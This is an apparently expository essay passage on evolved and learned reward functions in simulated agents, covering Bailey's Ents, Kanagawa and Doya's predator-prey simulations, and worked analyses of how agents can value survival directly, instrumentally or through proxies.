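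An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will open the box to get the food. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 will rest unless it also has a reward for opening boxes. Someone who saw only the evolved rewards might conclude that open boxes were more useful in the second agent's world, when the only difference is the discount factor. Booth and colleagues later found the same kind of dependence for the thirsty forager.

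Damoulas also tested unstable worlds, in which the effects of actions flipped at intervals, and only the two models with learning adapted. If two actions swap their effects, an agent that inherits a high value for the first action will keep choosing it, while an agent that inherits a reward for the effect can learn which action now produces it. The inherited reward stays useful as long as the effect remains good for the agent.

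Damoulas assumes that survival is the primary goal of most, if not all, behaviour, but his results do not require the agents to have that goal. Their rewards changed when he changed the fitness function or the discount factor, even though the agents had no access to their fitness scores.

### Rewards that change from mother to daughter

If a world changes so that an inherited liking becomes harmful, a population like Ackley and Littman's has to wait for mutations. Bailey simulated agents called Ents, whose rewards change with experience, in a three-dimensional world where edible plants grow and compete for space. Ents die after 200 seconds of simulated time, or sooner if they starve or others eat them. Two Ents produce a child when they touch while one of them is ready to breed.

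The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

R = θ_food × food eaten + θ_birth × offspring + θ_pain × pain + a weighted term for each of four currencies

A currency is something that one Ent can give to another. The relevant currency here is coins, which drop onto the ground, have no use, and take time and energy to collect. Bailey set the starting weights by hand at 0.3 per unit of food, 1 per offspring and 0.3 per coin. An Ent that dies early, from starvation or predation, receives a reward of −1. The pain weight never changes, but Ents can adjust all the others.

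Each Ent inherits from its mother both the weights and an expectation of how much reward it should have collected from each source by a given age. Bailey's algorithm, called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), makes the following update whenever an Ent becomes a mother:

1. Add up the reward she has collected from each source since birth.
2. Compare each total with the expected total for her age, in bands of 20 seconds.
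3. If a total is higher than expected, raise that source's weight and expectation by a fixed amount. If it is lower, reduce both.
4. Pass the new weights and expectations on to the offspring.

Suppose a 90-second-old mother expected a total of 7.5 but has collected 20 coins at 0.3 each, for a total of 6. With an invented adjustment of 0.01, her offspring's coin weight falls to 0.29. If she had collected 30 coins, for a total of 9, it would rise to 0.31. The algorithm does not check whether coins are useful, but their harm still affects the weights because Ents that spend too much time on coins have fewer offspring and so make fewer updates. An Ent that collects coins until it starves, without breeding, makes none.

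This differs from ordinary genetic inheritance because what a mother experienced changes what her offspring inherit. In biology, this would be called Lamarckian inheritance, and it's closer to how parents teach values to their children.

The Ents also share a single policy, which they all train together. An Ent with a low coin weight therefore behaves like a neighbour that senses the same things but has a high coin weight. The weights affect behaviour through the shared policy, which gradually changes to suit the rewards that most Ents receive. Bailey calls this a dynamic majority vote.

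### The coins challenge

Bailey first measured how many coins a population with fixed behaviour could withstand. With up to 30 coins every 10 seconds, the population survived as reliably as before. With 50 or more, it always died out because the Ents spent so much time on coins that they ate and bred too little.

He then started populations at 10 coins every 10 seconds and raised the supply steadily, reaching 107 or 150 coins after 10,000 seconds. The runs lasted up to 20,000 seconds. In some, the genes for the Ents' bodies could also evolve. These genes set traits such as body size and maximum lifespan, separately from the reward weights. The table gives the number of populations that survived:

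| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning without reward updates delayed extinction but did not prevent it. A policy that ignored most coins might well have earned more reward in the long run, through extra meals and births and fewer early deaths, but the Ents did not find it in time. With reward updates, the coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, while the weights for food and birth hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

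When body genes could also evolve, every population died out under the faster rise in coins. Bailey suggests that harmful gene combinations weakened the populations before the rewards had time to adjust. Under the slower rise, the surviving populations became very large. In the example he describes, the Ents were smaller, bred earlier and had a maximum lifespan of about 118 seconds instead of 200. By the end, they were collecting nearly every coin. The population had become less likely to die out even though its members lived shorter lives, so its persistence isn't evidence that individual Ents were getting better at staying alive.

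### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar objects

Coins do harm only by wasting time. To test direct effects, Bailey turned them into "vitamins", which add energy and make breeding more likely, or "poisons", which do the opposite. He let the rewards change but kept the body genes fixed.

All 12 populations with vitamins survived, and the weight for collecting vitamins rose to its maximum of 1. The weight for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones, as the Ents came to rely on vitamins for energy. With a weak poison and a slow rise in its supply, 9 of 12 populations survived, and the weight for collecting poison fell to about 0.01. With a stronger poison and a faster rise, all 12 died out. Bailey changed the strength and the speed together, so these runs don't show which was responsible for the extinctions.

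In another experiment, the Ents had never seen a coin and started with a coin weight of only 0.001. They ignored ordinary coins for the full 20,000 seconds. When the objects were vitamins, some Ents picked up a few by chance, and the weight reached its maximum after about 15,000 seconds. The population could acquire a strong new liking, but only because Bailey had already put a term for these objects into the reward function, since RULE can't add new terms.

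Bailey also checked whether updating could go wrong by raising the weights simply because higher weights give the Ents more reward for the same behaviour. He found no systematic rise when the supply of coins was constant, and suggests that the need to survive may limit the weights. He leaves open whether this would hold in a more complex world.

### What the penalty for early death did

The fixed penalty of −1 for an early death explicitly encourages the Ents to survive, although Bailey describes them as adjusting their rewards without such encouragement. The penalty cannot explain why reward updates saved most populations, because the populations that died out had the same penalty. At the starting weights, it was only as large as the reward an Ent could get from three or four coins. An Ent received it only once, too late to change its own behaviour, though the shared policy could still learn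 from its death.

This penalty stayed the same throughout in the surviving populations, but their reward functions lost most of the weight they gave to coins because agents that collected fewer coins had more offspring. This change does not show that the agents came to care more about survival.

Bailey makes a broader argument against inferring a population's goal from its rewards. He imagines a population in which the reward for eating rises to its maximum while all the others fall. Heavy eating might be an advantage because it starves out a second species that competes for space, and the population could have gained the same advantage in some other way. The high reward would then not show that eating itself matters most for survival.

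## Evolved rewards for food, movement, fear and company

In the Cyber Rodent experiments and in Bailey's world of Ents, people chose the starting rewards for basic needs such as energy. Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, left more to selection. Their agents start with reward weights close to zero, so the first generation gets almost no reward for eating. Their work grew out of earlier robot experiments, such as those in Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya's *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*.

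*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) studied rewards for eating and moving. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025, revised 2026) added predators and rewards for seeing predators and other prey.

### Living on an energy budget

The agents in the 2024 study are discs that push themselves around a walled rectangle with two motors. An agent eats a food item by touching it with its front, which gives it one unit of energy. Its energy changes on every step as follows:

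new energy = old energy + food eaten − 0.00002 × motor force − 0.001

To stay alive, an agent that kept still would need one food item every 1,000 steps, while one that ran its motors at full force would need one about every 300 steps.

Each agent also has a chance of dying on every step:

chance of death = κ / (1 + α × exp(β × energy)) + α′ × exp(β′ × age)

The first part represents hunger. It is close to 1% per step at zero energy and falls as energy rises. The second part represents ageing. It starts at only 2 in 10 million per step but grows exponentially. With the published settings, an agent that never went hungry would have about a 73% chance of reaching 500,000 steps and a 7% chance of reaching a million.

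The chance of having a child depends on energy alone:

chance of birth = κ_b / (1 + exp(ζ − β_b × energy))

This version of the formula comes from the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper prints it without ζ or the minus sign, which would make well-fed agents breed less, although its text says they breed more. In the corrected formula, κ_b is the highest possible chance of breeding, and an agent reaches half of it when its energy equals ζ / β_b. With invented values of ζ = 10 and β_b = 0.4, an agent would have 2% of the highest chance at 15 units of energy, 50% at 25 and 98% at 35.

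In the 2024 study, a child takes 40% of its parent's energy, which puts the parent closer to starvation. For example, a parent with 30 units would give 12 to its child and keep 18. The child appears near its parent, and the birth fails if the program cannot find a free spot in ten tries, so crowding also limits births.

No program scores these agents, but researchers still decide how harsh their world is. Kanagawa and Doya tried several settings for how much energy the agents used, with ten runs of about a million steps for each. No population died out with the settings they eventually chose. Doubling the energy needed to stay alive wiped out nine of ten populations, and doubling the energy needed to move wiped out all ten.

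### Inherited rewards and untrained newborns

Every agent in the 2024 study has a reward function with two weights:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × motor force

The factor of 0.01 is there because an agent can move on every step but eats only occasionally. A child inherits both weights from its only parent, with a random change to each, and keeps them for life. Most changes are small, but a few are large because the program draws them from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. The program keeps both weights between −10 and 10.

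A child inherits none of its parent's skill. Its policy is a neural network with random initial connections, so the child moves at random at first. The network receives the agent's speed, its energy and what its sensors detect, and it sets the force of each motor. After every 1,024 steps, the agent improves the network with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The inherited weights are therefore primary rewards, and the agent has to learn everything else. This avoids Singh and colleagues' objection to Ackley and Littman's experiment, in which agents inherited something closer to a learned value function.

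A newborn has little time to learn. If it starts with 12 units of energy and uses 0.003 per step, it will run out after 4,000 steps, or about four updates of its policy, unless it eats. The average agent in the standard world lived for 6,310 steps, or about six updates. Yet a run of 10.24 million steps contained only 300 to 400 generations, or one every 26,000 to 34,000 steps. Agents that became parents must therefore have lived much longer than average, and most agents must have died young. Selection under these conditions should favour rewards that help agents learn to forage quickly, even if other rewards would produce better foragers in the long run.

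### Food, and two kinds of reward for movement

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard world five times with different random numbers, starting each time with 50 agents. Nearly all of the last 5,000 agents in each run had a positive weight for food, usually above 4. Their weights for movement were slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two.

A slightly negative weight on movement makes sense as a form of fatigue, since it discourages agents from wasting energy. A strongly positive weight is more surprising because it encourages waste. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that it helps newborns, which have no experience of food and might otherwise have no reason to move. An agent that is rewarded for moving will run into food sooner and can then learn to look for it. The same weight would be a handicap once the agent knows how to forage. A weight that fell with age might combine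 the advantages of both, but these agents cannot change their weights.

Mutation alone can also produce large weights. Kanagawa and Doya simulated weights that mutated without selection. The weights stayed near zero at first but eventually spread towards the limits. Each mutation adds a change drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02. The scales of successive Cauchy changes add up, so the total change after 350 mutations has a scale of 350 × 0.02 = 7. Without selection, and ignoring the limits, a weight would therefore be more than 7 away from zero about half the time.

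The strong liking for food is still good evidence of selection because the weight was positive in all five runs, which would happen one time in 32 if mutation alone decided the sign. The 5,000 agents in a run are all relatives, so they do not count as 5,000 independent results. The two runs with strongly positive movement weights are weaker evidence, since chance could easily have produced them. The slightly negative weights are harder to attribute to chance, because a weight that mutated 350 times without selection would end up within 1 of zero only about 9% of the time. The 2025 study gives more support to the idea that enjoying movement can be useful, since prey evolved a positive weight for it in all five standard runs.

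### How food supply affected evolution

In further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya changed the size of the world while keeping the food supply the same. They also clustered the food, either in the centre or in a corner. The corner cluster moved to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items.

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per step |
|---|---|---|
| Small (360 × 360) | 120,668 | 0.0045 |
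| Standard (480 × 360) | 6,310 | 0.0010 |
| Large (480 × 480) | 5,718 | 0.0008 |
| Cluster in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 |
| Moving cluster | 6,794 | 0.00096 |

The small world has three-quarters the area of the standard one, but its agents lived 19 times as long. They evolved only a weak liking for food and no consistent reward for movement. In the world with food in the centre, the reward weights hardly changed. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that food was so easy to get in these worlds that selection became weak, and that too much food can stop rewards from evolving.

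Weak selection can't be the whole explanation, because weights that mutate without selection still drift away from zero. The long lifetimes probably matter too. In a population of constant size, if agents live 19 times as long, there are only a nineteenth as many births, and so a nineteenth as many mutations. All the runs lasted about the same number of steps, so the weights in the small world had far fewer chances to change. A longer run might show that plentiful food only slows the evolution of a liking for food.

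In the large world, the weights for food were again positive, and those for movement were slightly lower than in the standard world. With the moving cluster, movement had a mostly negative weight in all five runs, compared with three out of five in the standard world. Kanagawa and Doya argue that agents depend more on learning when food is concentrated in one place, which favours rewards that save energy. This is plausible, but the difference is only two runs. If two of the ten runs were going to produce positive weights wherever the food was, both would be in the same world 44% of the time by chance.

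### Poor food and poison

Kanagawa and Doya next gave the agents a choice of foods. One world had up to 90 normal items and up to 30 poor ones, each worth only 0.2 units of energy. Another had up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. Eating a poisonous item reduced the agent's energy by either 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). The agents' sensors could distinguish the kinds of food, and each kind had its own reward weight.

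The weight for normal food became strongly positive in every run. The weight for poor food varied from negative to positive, so agents in some runs evolved a dislike of something that fed them. In most runs, agents also evolved a positive weight for poison, even though it harmed them.

Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a dislike of poor food can help an agent concentrate on better food. If poor items are worth 0.2 units and normal ones 1 unit, a detour to a poor item may use up more than the item provides. They have no similar explanation for the liking for poison, but point out that the agents liked normal food more. They compare the variable weights to individual tastes, which can differ widely as long as the most important preference is preserved.

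Selection against eating poison may have been weak. If three out of four items were normal, an agent that ate everything it touched would still gain at least 0.6 units per item on average. It could survive and breed, although agents that avoided poison would do better. By contrast, Bailey's surviving populations lost nearly all their liking for a weak poison, but his poison also made breeding less likely.

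### Adding predators

Charles Darwin observed that Galápagos animals, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. Biologists have long suspected that predators cause fear to evolve, but they cannot easily rerun evolution with and without predators. Kanagawa and Doya built their second simulation to do this. Like Samuelson and Swinkels in their discussion of snakes, they start from the fact that an animal cannot learn from its own death.

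The prey are much like the agents in the first study. Predators are 1.4 times as wide and cannot eat the food items. They eat prey by touching them with the mouth, which covers part of their front, and gain 60% of the energy of each prey they eat. Kanagawa and Doya say this is 6 to 10 units per catch. According to their text, prey need 20 to 30 units to breed and predators need 240 to 260, so a predator must eat many prey before it can breed.

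The reward function now has four weights:

reward = w_eat × meals + 0.01 × w_act × motor force + 0.1 × w_prey × closeness of nearest prey + 0.1 × w_pred × closeness of nearest predator

Here the motor force is a fraction of its maximum. Closeness is a sensor reading that is 0 when nothing is in range and 1 at contact. Prey and predators have the same four weights but evolve them separately. Kanagawa and Doya describe prey with a negative w_pred as having fear and call a positive w_prey a social reward.

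The table shows how this works for a prey running at full force, with invented weights of 5 for eating, 1 for movement, 4 for other prey and −20 for predators.

| What happens in one step | Reward |
|---|---|
| It eats, with no other animal in view | 5.01 |
| It sees another prey (closeness 0.5) | 0.21 |
| It sees a predator (closeness 0.5) | −0.99 |
| A predator is right behind it | 0.01 |

Seeing the predator for five steps cancels the reward from a meal. The prey can learn from this penalty without being bitten, because it comes from sight alone. But the prey's sensors cover only a 120-degree arc in front of it (last row), so the penalty disappears as soon as the prey turns its back, even if the predator is still chasing.

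Each run starts with 150 prey and 10 predators, all with weights close to zero, and lasts for 10.24 million steps. The world can hold up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times, each with a different seed for the random number generator. The runs lasted 473 to 501 generations for prey but only 47 to 59 for predators. The two populations rose and fell in turn, in cycles of about a million steps, as more prey fed more predators, which then reduced the number of prey.

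### Fear and company

Both species evolved a positive reward for eating in the standard version. In three of the five runs, most prey also evolved a negative reward for seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong liking for other prey.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups protected the prey in those two runs, so they no longer needed to avoid predators individually. This could explain why fear was unnecessary, but not why the prey liked predators. In an earlier version of the paper, Kanagawa and Doya proposed that following a predator may lead to food, because predators chase prey. It might also help that predators can bite only with the front, so prey that follow close behind one are fairly safe.

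The predators in the same two runs had a reward of about zero for seeing prey, while in most other runs this reward was positive. Kanagawa and Doya think these predators had less need to look for prey because the prey approached them. The predators may instead have happened to evolve little interest in prey. That could have made them less dangerous, so liking them would have done the prey less harm. Two runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

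Predators in most runs also liked seeing other predators, perhaps because following one can lead to prey. Their reward for movement was positive in some runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to the difficulty of hunting, which makes saving energy more important. Chance probably affected the predators' rewards more than the prey's, because the predator population averaged only about 20 to 25 animals and went through a tenth as many generations.

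### Two lineages in one population

The average reward weights in a population can hide large differences between its members. Kanagawa and Doya traced the ancestry of every prey in the first run and found that the population had split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Most members of one lineage, P1, had a positive reward for seeing predators, while most members of the other, P2, had negative rewards for seeing predators and other prey.

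The two lineages behaved as expected from their rewards. P1 prey lived in larger groups, while P2 prey were more often alone. When a predator came within half of the sensors' range, P2 prey turned away more sharply. P2 became the larger lineage between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar splits occurred in the other runs, though the fearful lineage did not always dominate.

Kanagawa and Doya interpret the split as two defences, grouping and individual escape. They also suggest that differing from the majority can be an advantage, which would help both lineages survive. For example, if most prey flee from predators, those that stay may have more food. The measurements show that the lineages acted differently, but not that company made P1 prey safer. The measure of escape is also ambiguous, because a prey that turns sharply may be starting to flee or may only be turning so that it no longer sees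 something unpleasant.

The relationship between fear and company also changed when Kanagawa and Doya revised their simulation. In the earlier version, prey that feared predators almost always liked other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya concluded that social rewards evolved before fear. In the first run of the revised version, the largest cluster of prey had negative weights for both predators and prey. Fear evolved in both versions, but the order and combination of rewards may depend on details of the simulation.

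### Better hunters and scarcer food

Kanagawa and Doya then gave predators small, medium or large mouths to vary how well they could hunt. Larger mouths reduced the number of prey but hardly affected the number of predators. Prey that faced large-mouthed predators evolved a stronger fear of them, a greater liking for company and a weaker reward for food.

As with the worm-eating bird, a weight matters only in relation to the others, so the weaker reward for food does not mean that these prey needed less food. Safety made up a larger share of their total reward, and they may have eaten less to stay safer.

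A smaller food supply had little effect on fear, probably because it made life harder for predators as well as prey. It did make prey less fond of one another, which makes sense if nearby animals compete for the same food.

Some large-mouthed predators evolved a negative reward for eating, even though a predator that never eats will starve. They must have caught their prey by accident or while pursuing another reward, such as the sight of prey. A large mouth makes this easier because almost any contact at the front counts as a catch. Samuelson and Swinkels had argued that a taste only needs to motivate behaviour that would not happen anyway, and these predators would be an extreme case.

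Kanagawa and Doya attribute the result to the danger of overhunting. In one run with large mouths, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out after about 2 million steps. Just before this, the predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that greed is not a stable strategy when hunting is easy.

Restraint poses a familiar problem, however, because a predator that spares its prey leaves more for greedier rivals, which should then have more offspring. A population of restrained predators may last longer, but that does not explain how restraint spread within it. Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the run that ended in extinction with another in their comparison. This is reasonable for measuring predators' rewards late in a run, since there were no predators left to measure, but it removes a case in which greedy predators evolved and so makes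 restraint look more typical than it was.

### A liking for pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to test whether any danger would produce fear. An agent that touches a pitfall loses 10 units of energy, as much as it gains from ten food items. This can bring the agent close to starvation but does not kill it directly. In the reward function, a weight for seeing pitfalls replaces the weight for predators.

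In every run, the agents evolved a positive reward for approaching pitfalls. Food appears at random throughout the world, and agents eat most of what is in safe areas, so uneaten food collects around the pitfalls. An agent that goes there can find more to eat. Ignoring the extra risk of starvation, the trip increases its energy if

extra food found > 10 × chance of hitting a pitfall

For example, a visit that brings in three extra items is worthwhile on average if the chance of a collision is below 30%. The advantage also depends on what other agents do. If all of them liked pitfalls equally, they would eat the food there and leave more in the safe areas.

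In the earlier version of the study, collisions caused more than 80% of deaths in the world with pitfalls, while predators in the standard world ate only 1% of the prey. The agents in that version still evolved a liking for collisions, and those with a stronger liking had more offspring.

Kanagawa and Doya take the experiment as a sign that fear evolves mainly in response to predators that actively hunt. But pitfalls differ from predators in at least three ways: they do not kill on contact, chase anything or move. The lack of movement may matter most, because food can collect around a danger only if the danger stays in one place.

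Another experiment in the earlier version supports this reading. Kanagawa and Doya prevented the predators' rewards from evolving, which left them close to zero, so the predators never learned to hunt well. They still moved around and could eat prey that they touched. Prey evolved fear more readily than they did with evolving predators, and most of them also disliked company. Avoidance worked well, since prey with a more negative reward for seeing predators were less likely to be eaten. The experiments with mouth sizes suggest that better hunters produce more fear, but this result is hard to reconcile with such a simple rule. Fear may evolve most easily when a danger is serious and an animal can do something about it. Testing moving objects that do the same damage as a pitfall, or pitfalls with no food near them, would help to separate these possibilities.

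### What the reward functions could not express

The pitfall result also depends on the form of the reward function. Ideally, an agent would prefer to go near a pitfall without touching it. The agents could not evolve this preference because each has only one weight for pitfalls, which it multiplies by closeness. A positive weight makes the reward rise until the moment of contact, while a negative weight makes the agent avoid the nearby food as well. Selection favored the positive weight because it brought in more food.

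Each of the other rewards in the two studies is a fixed weight multiplied by an input that Kanagawa and Doya chose, so no agent could evolve a fear of a predator behind it, or a liking for company that grew stronger when a predator was near. Each run of the second study took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor, which partly explains why each setting had only about five runs.

The most important omission is that neither reward function has a term for being alive or for the agent's energy level, although energy almost entirely determines how long an agent lives and how many children it has. The policy network receives the energy level as an input, so an agent can in principle learn to act differently when its energy is low. But a meal brings the same reward to a starving agent as to a full one, whereas the reward of the forager in the grid world depended on its hunger. An agent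 that loses 10 units of energy to a pitfall also receives no penalty for the loss itself.

Mutation in these simulations can change the size and sign of a weight, but it cannot add a new input. Selection could therefore adjust the rewards for food, movement, and the sight of pitfalls and other animals, but it could not create a direct reward for survival, however strongly it favoured agents that stayed alive. The fact that no agent evolved such a reward therefore does not show whether selection would favour one. To find out, researchers would have to add a weight for energy or for each step of life, start it near zero like the others, and see whether it grew.

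## Valuing survival directly or through proxies

The agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations could not evolve a reward for staying alive, but many looked for food, saved energy and avoided predators, all of which helped them live longer. Whether such agents value survival depends on what "value" means and on what they would do if these habits no longer kept them alive.

### Three places where survival can count

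Survival can be a criterion for selection, a term in the reward function or a goal an agent learns. It can be one of these without being the others.

Survival affects selection if dying reduces the number of offspring an agent leaves. This is true of Kanagawa and Doya's agents but not of Singh and colleagues' foragers, which cannot die early. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) describe survival to reproductive age as a minimal criterion, which organisms either meet or fail to meet. They argue that evolution has no objective to maximise, and that this criterion alone was enough to produce abilities as different as flight, vision and hearing. But organisms that meet the criterion also differ in how many offspring they leave. Selection can also shorten lives, as it did in one of Bailey's growing populations.

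A reward function values survival directly if it has a term for living or dying, such as Bailey's penalty of −1 for an early death. A reward for a healthy energy level would come close. Hamidi and Deacon discuss homeostatic theories of motivation, which trace reward to the feedback mechanisms that regulate the body. But a predator could still catch an agent with a perfect energy level.

The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes an agent's success metric, which it uses to represent how valuable a state is, from the target states it learns to pursue. An agent rewarded for every step it survives has survival as its success metric, but its learned target might be sitting in trees, because trees were safe where it learned. It might then stay in a tree that was on fire. Conversely, an agent rewarded only for food may learn to protect its life because it can't eat when it is dead.

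Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions meant to express human goals often mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. Evolved reward functions also mix the two. The thirsty forager gets reward for quenching its thirst whether or not it goes on to eat, although the search favoured that reward only because it led to more meals.

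### Direct, instrumental and correlated concern

An agent has a direct concern for survival if it prefers to live longer even when the extra time brings nothing else it values. Its concern is instrumental if it protects its life to get something else, such as food. Its concern is merely correlated if it pursues or avoids things in ways that were correlated with survival in the past, whether or not doing so keeps it alive now.

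Three choices help to tell these apart:

| Concern for survival | A long, safe life without food, or a short life with food | Sweet food that the agent knows is deadly | A hazard beside food becomes deadlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses the safe life | Refuses it | Keeps further away |
| Instrumental | Chooses the life with food | Refuses it if it expects enough food later | Stays away once the risk costs more food than the visit brings |
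| Merely correlated | Chooses whichever has more of what it likes | Eats it if it likes sweetness | Behaves as before |

The agent must be unable to starve in the safe life, because otherwise the lack of food would be a danger. The table also assumes that each agent has only one kind of concern. Real animals may combine all three, and a strong enough liking for sweetness could outweigh a direct concern for survival.

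In the hazard test, the agent must know what it is choosing, since an agent that mistakes poison for fruit may still care a great deal about its life. The danger should also be unlike anything the agent's ancestors faced. Prey with an evolved fear of predators might pass the test because of that fear alone if the hazard looked like a predator. They would also avoid a harmless predator behind glass, and they might approach a deadly machine that looked like nothing they had inherited a fear of.

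Changing the food and the hazard separately also helps. Food collected around pitfalls, so Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding. If researchers removed that food and the agents still approached the pitfalls, they would be doing so because they found pitfalls rewarding, not because they were looking for food.

### A risky meal or a longer life

An agent that values survival only as a means to getting food can behave the same way as one that values survival directly. In an invented example, an agent must choose between two ways of feeding for life. Option A yields 0.1 units of food per step, with a 0.01 chance of death on each step. Option B yields 0.05 units per step, with a 0.001 chance of death. On average, an agent that chooses A lives 100 steps and gets 10 units of food, while one that chooses B lives 1,000 steps and gets 50.

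Let r be the reward per step and d the chance of death per step. The value V of an option is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of carrying on, which the agent gets only if it survives:

V = r + γ(1 − d)V

Solving for V gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − d))

The chance of death therefore works like extra discounting. On option A, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives the future the same weight as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

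The formula treats death as a state with zero reward forever. Death could instead be defined as the probability that the agent will never observe anything again. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the two definitions are equivalent for agents that maximise value.

| Source of reward | Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
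|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.99 | 5.03 | 4.55 | A |
| Food | 0.999 | 9.10 | 25.0 | B |
| 1 for each step alive | 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | B |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the food-rewarded agent chooses A even though B would bring five times as much food over a lifetime, because most of B's extra food comes too late to count for much. With 0.999 it chooses B, and the switch happens at about 0.992. The agent rewarded for living prefers B at any discount factor above zero, because the chance of death is the only difference between the options that affects its reward.

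The second and third agents both choose B, so an observer could not tell from that choice which one is rewarded for living. A third option could distinguish them. Suppose option C is a sealed room with no food and no danger, where the agent never starves. An agent rewarded only for food values C at zero, whatever the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 1 for each step alive values C at 100, which is more than either A or B.

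An instrumental concern for survival can be strong, but never stronger than the agent's interest in its future rewards. For example, if a sweet poison tastes as good as six units of food, an agent with a food reward and a discount factor of 0.99 will eat it and die, because the best life available is worth only 5.03 units. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent will refuse any poison worth less than 25 units.

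### What a constant reward does

Adding the same constant c to every reward looks as if it should make no difference, and for an agent that cannot die it does not change which behaviour is best. The constant contributes

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to the value of every policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100c whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A fixed lifetime has the same effect, because every policy collects the constant the same number of times.

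If the agent can die, it collects the constant only while it is alive. The constant then adds 50.3c to option A and 91.0c to option B, but nothing to being dead. Here are the values for the food-rewarded agent with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Constant added to each step's reward | Value of A | Value of B | Value of dying at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | 4.55 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 6.03 | 6.37 | 0 |
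| −0.2 | −5.03 | −13.6 | 0 |

A positive constant rewards a mortal agent for being alive, and a negative one rewards it for dying. Any constant above about 0.012 makes the agent switch to the safer option. With a constant of −0.2, it would rather die at once, and if it had to choose between A and B, it would take A because A kills it sooner.

The reward functions from the early searches could therefore be dangerous for agents that can die. The best one for the thirsty forager gave a slightly negative reward in both hungry states, so a mortal forager that expected to stay hungry would receive less punishment by walking off a cliff than by staying alive.

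Even for an agent that cannot die, adding a constant to the reward can affect how quickly it learns. In a small example from *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), a negative constant greatly sped up Q-learning without changing the best policy, probably for the same reason that a small penalty for hunger helped the forager.

The effect of death appears in any task that can end early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test problems for learning programs, includes a world with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the attempt. It should continue for as long as possible if every reward is +1, and end the attempt immediately if every reward is −1.

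The same thing happens with rewards learned from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards failed every task and always ran to the time limit. With only negative rewards, agents in a task that could end in several ways finished sooner but succeeded less often. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses this effect by allowing only negative rewards in a landing task where an early end usually means success.

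In simulated movement, a program may stop an attempt when the body leaves a permitted region. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that researchers have paid too little attention to the danger of combining such early endings with negative rewards. A common remedy is an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the end. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to continue every finished task forever with a reward of zero. This makes the value of being finished explicit, though constants can still do harm.

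Death also breaks the guarantee behind potential-based shaping, because an agent that dies in a state with a high potential keeps the extra reward it gained by getting there. Suppose the potential of each cell in a corridor is 0.1 times its number, and a deadly pit is in cell 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts in cell 1 and reaches the pit in five steps gains 0.99⁵ × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.47 in extra reward, while an agent that lives forever ends up with −0.1. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a solution by Grzes, who gave every final state a potential of zero. Both agents then end up with −0.1, so the shaping no longer favors the one that dies.

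### Why an agent cannot learn from its own death

The formula assumes that the agent knows its chance of death, but an agent that learns only from its own single life never learns this. After many steps on both options, it will have found more food on A and died on neither. With a discount factor of 0.99, it will estimate A at 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 and B at 5. With 0.999, the estimates will be 100 and 50. It chooses A in both cases, so raising the discount factor no longer makes it choose the safer option, B.

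A reward for being alive does not teach an agent to avoid danger if the agent learns only from steps it survives. Every step it has learned from brought a reward of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it estimates the value of both a safer and a riskier option at 100 and has no reason to prefer the safer one. Kanagawa and Doya's agents learn this way, so if researchers added a reward for each step of life, selection might not favor it. A reward for energy would be more useful, since an agent's energy rises and falls while it can still learn.

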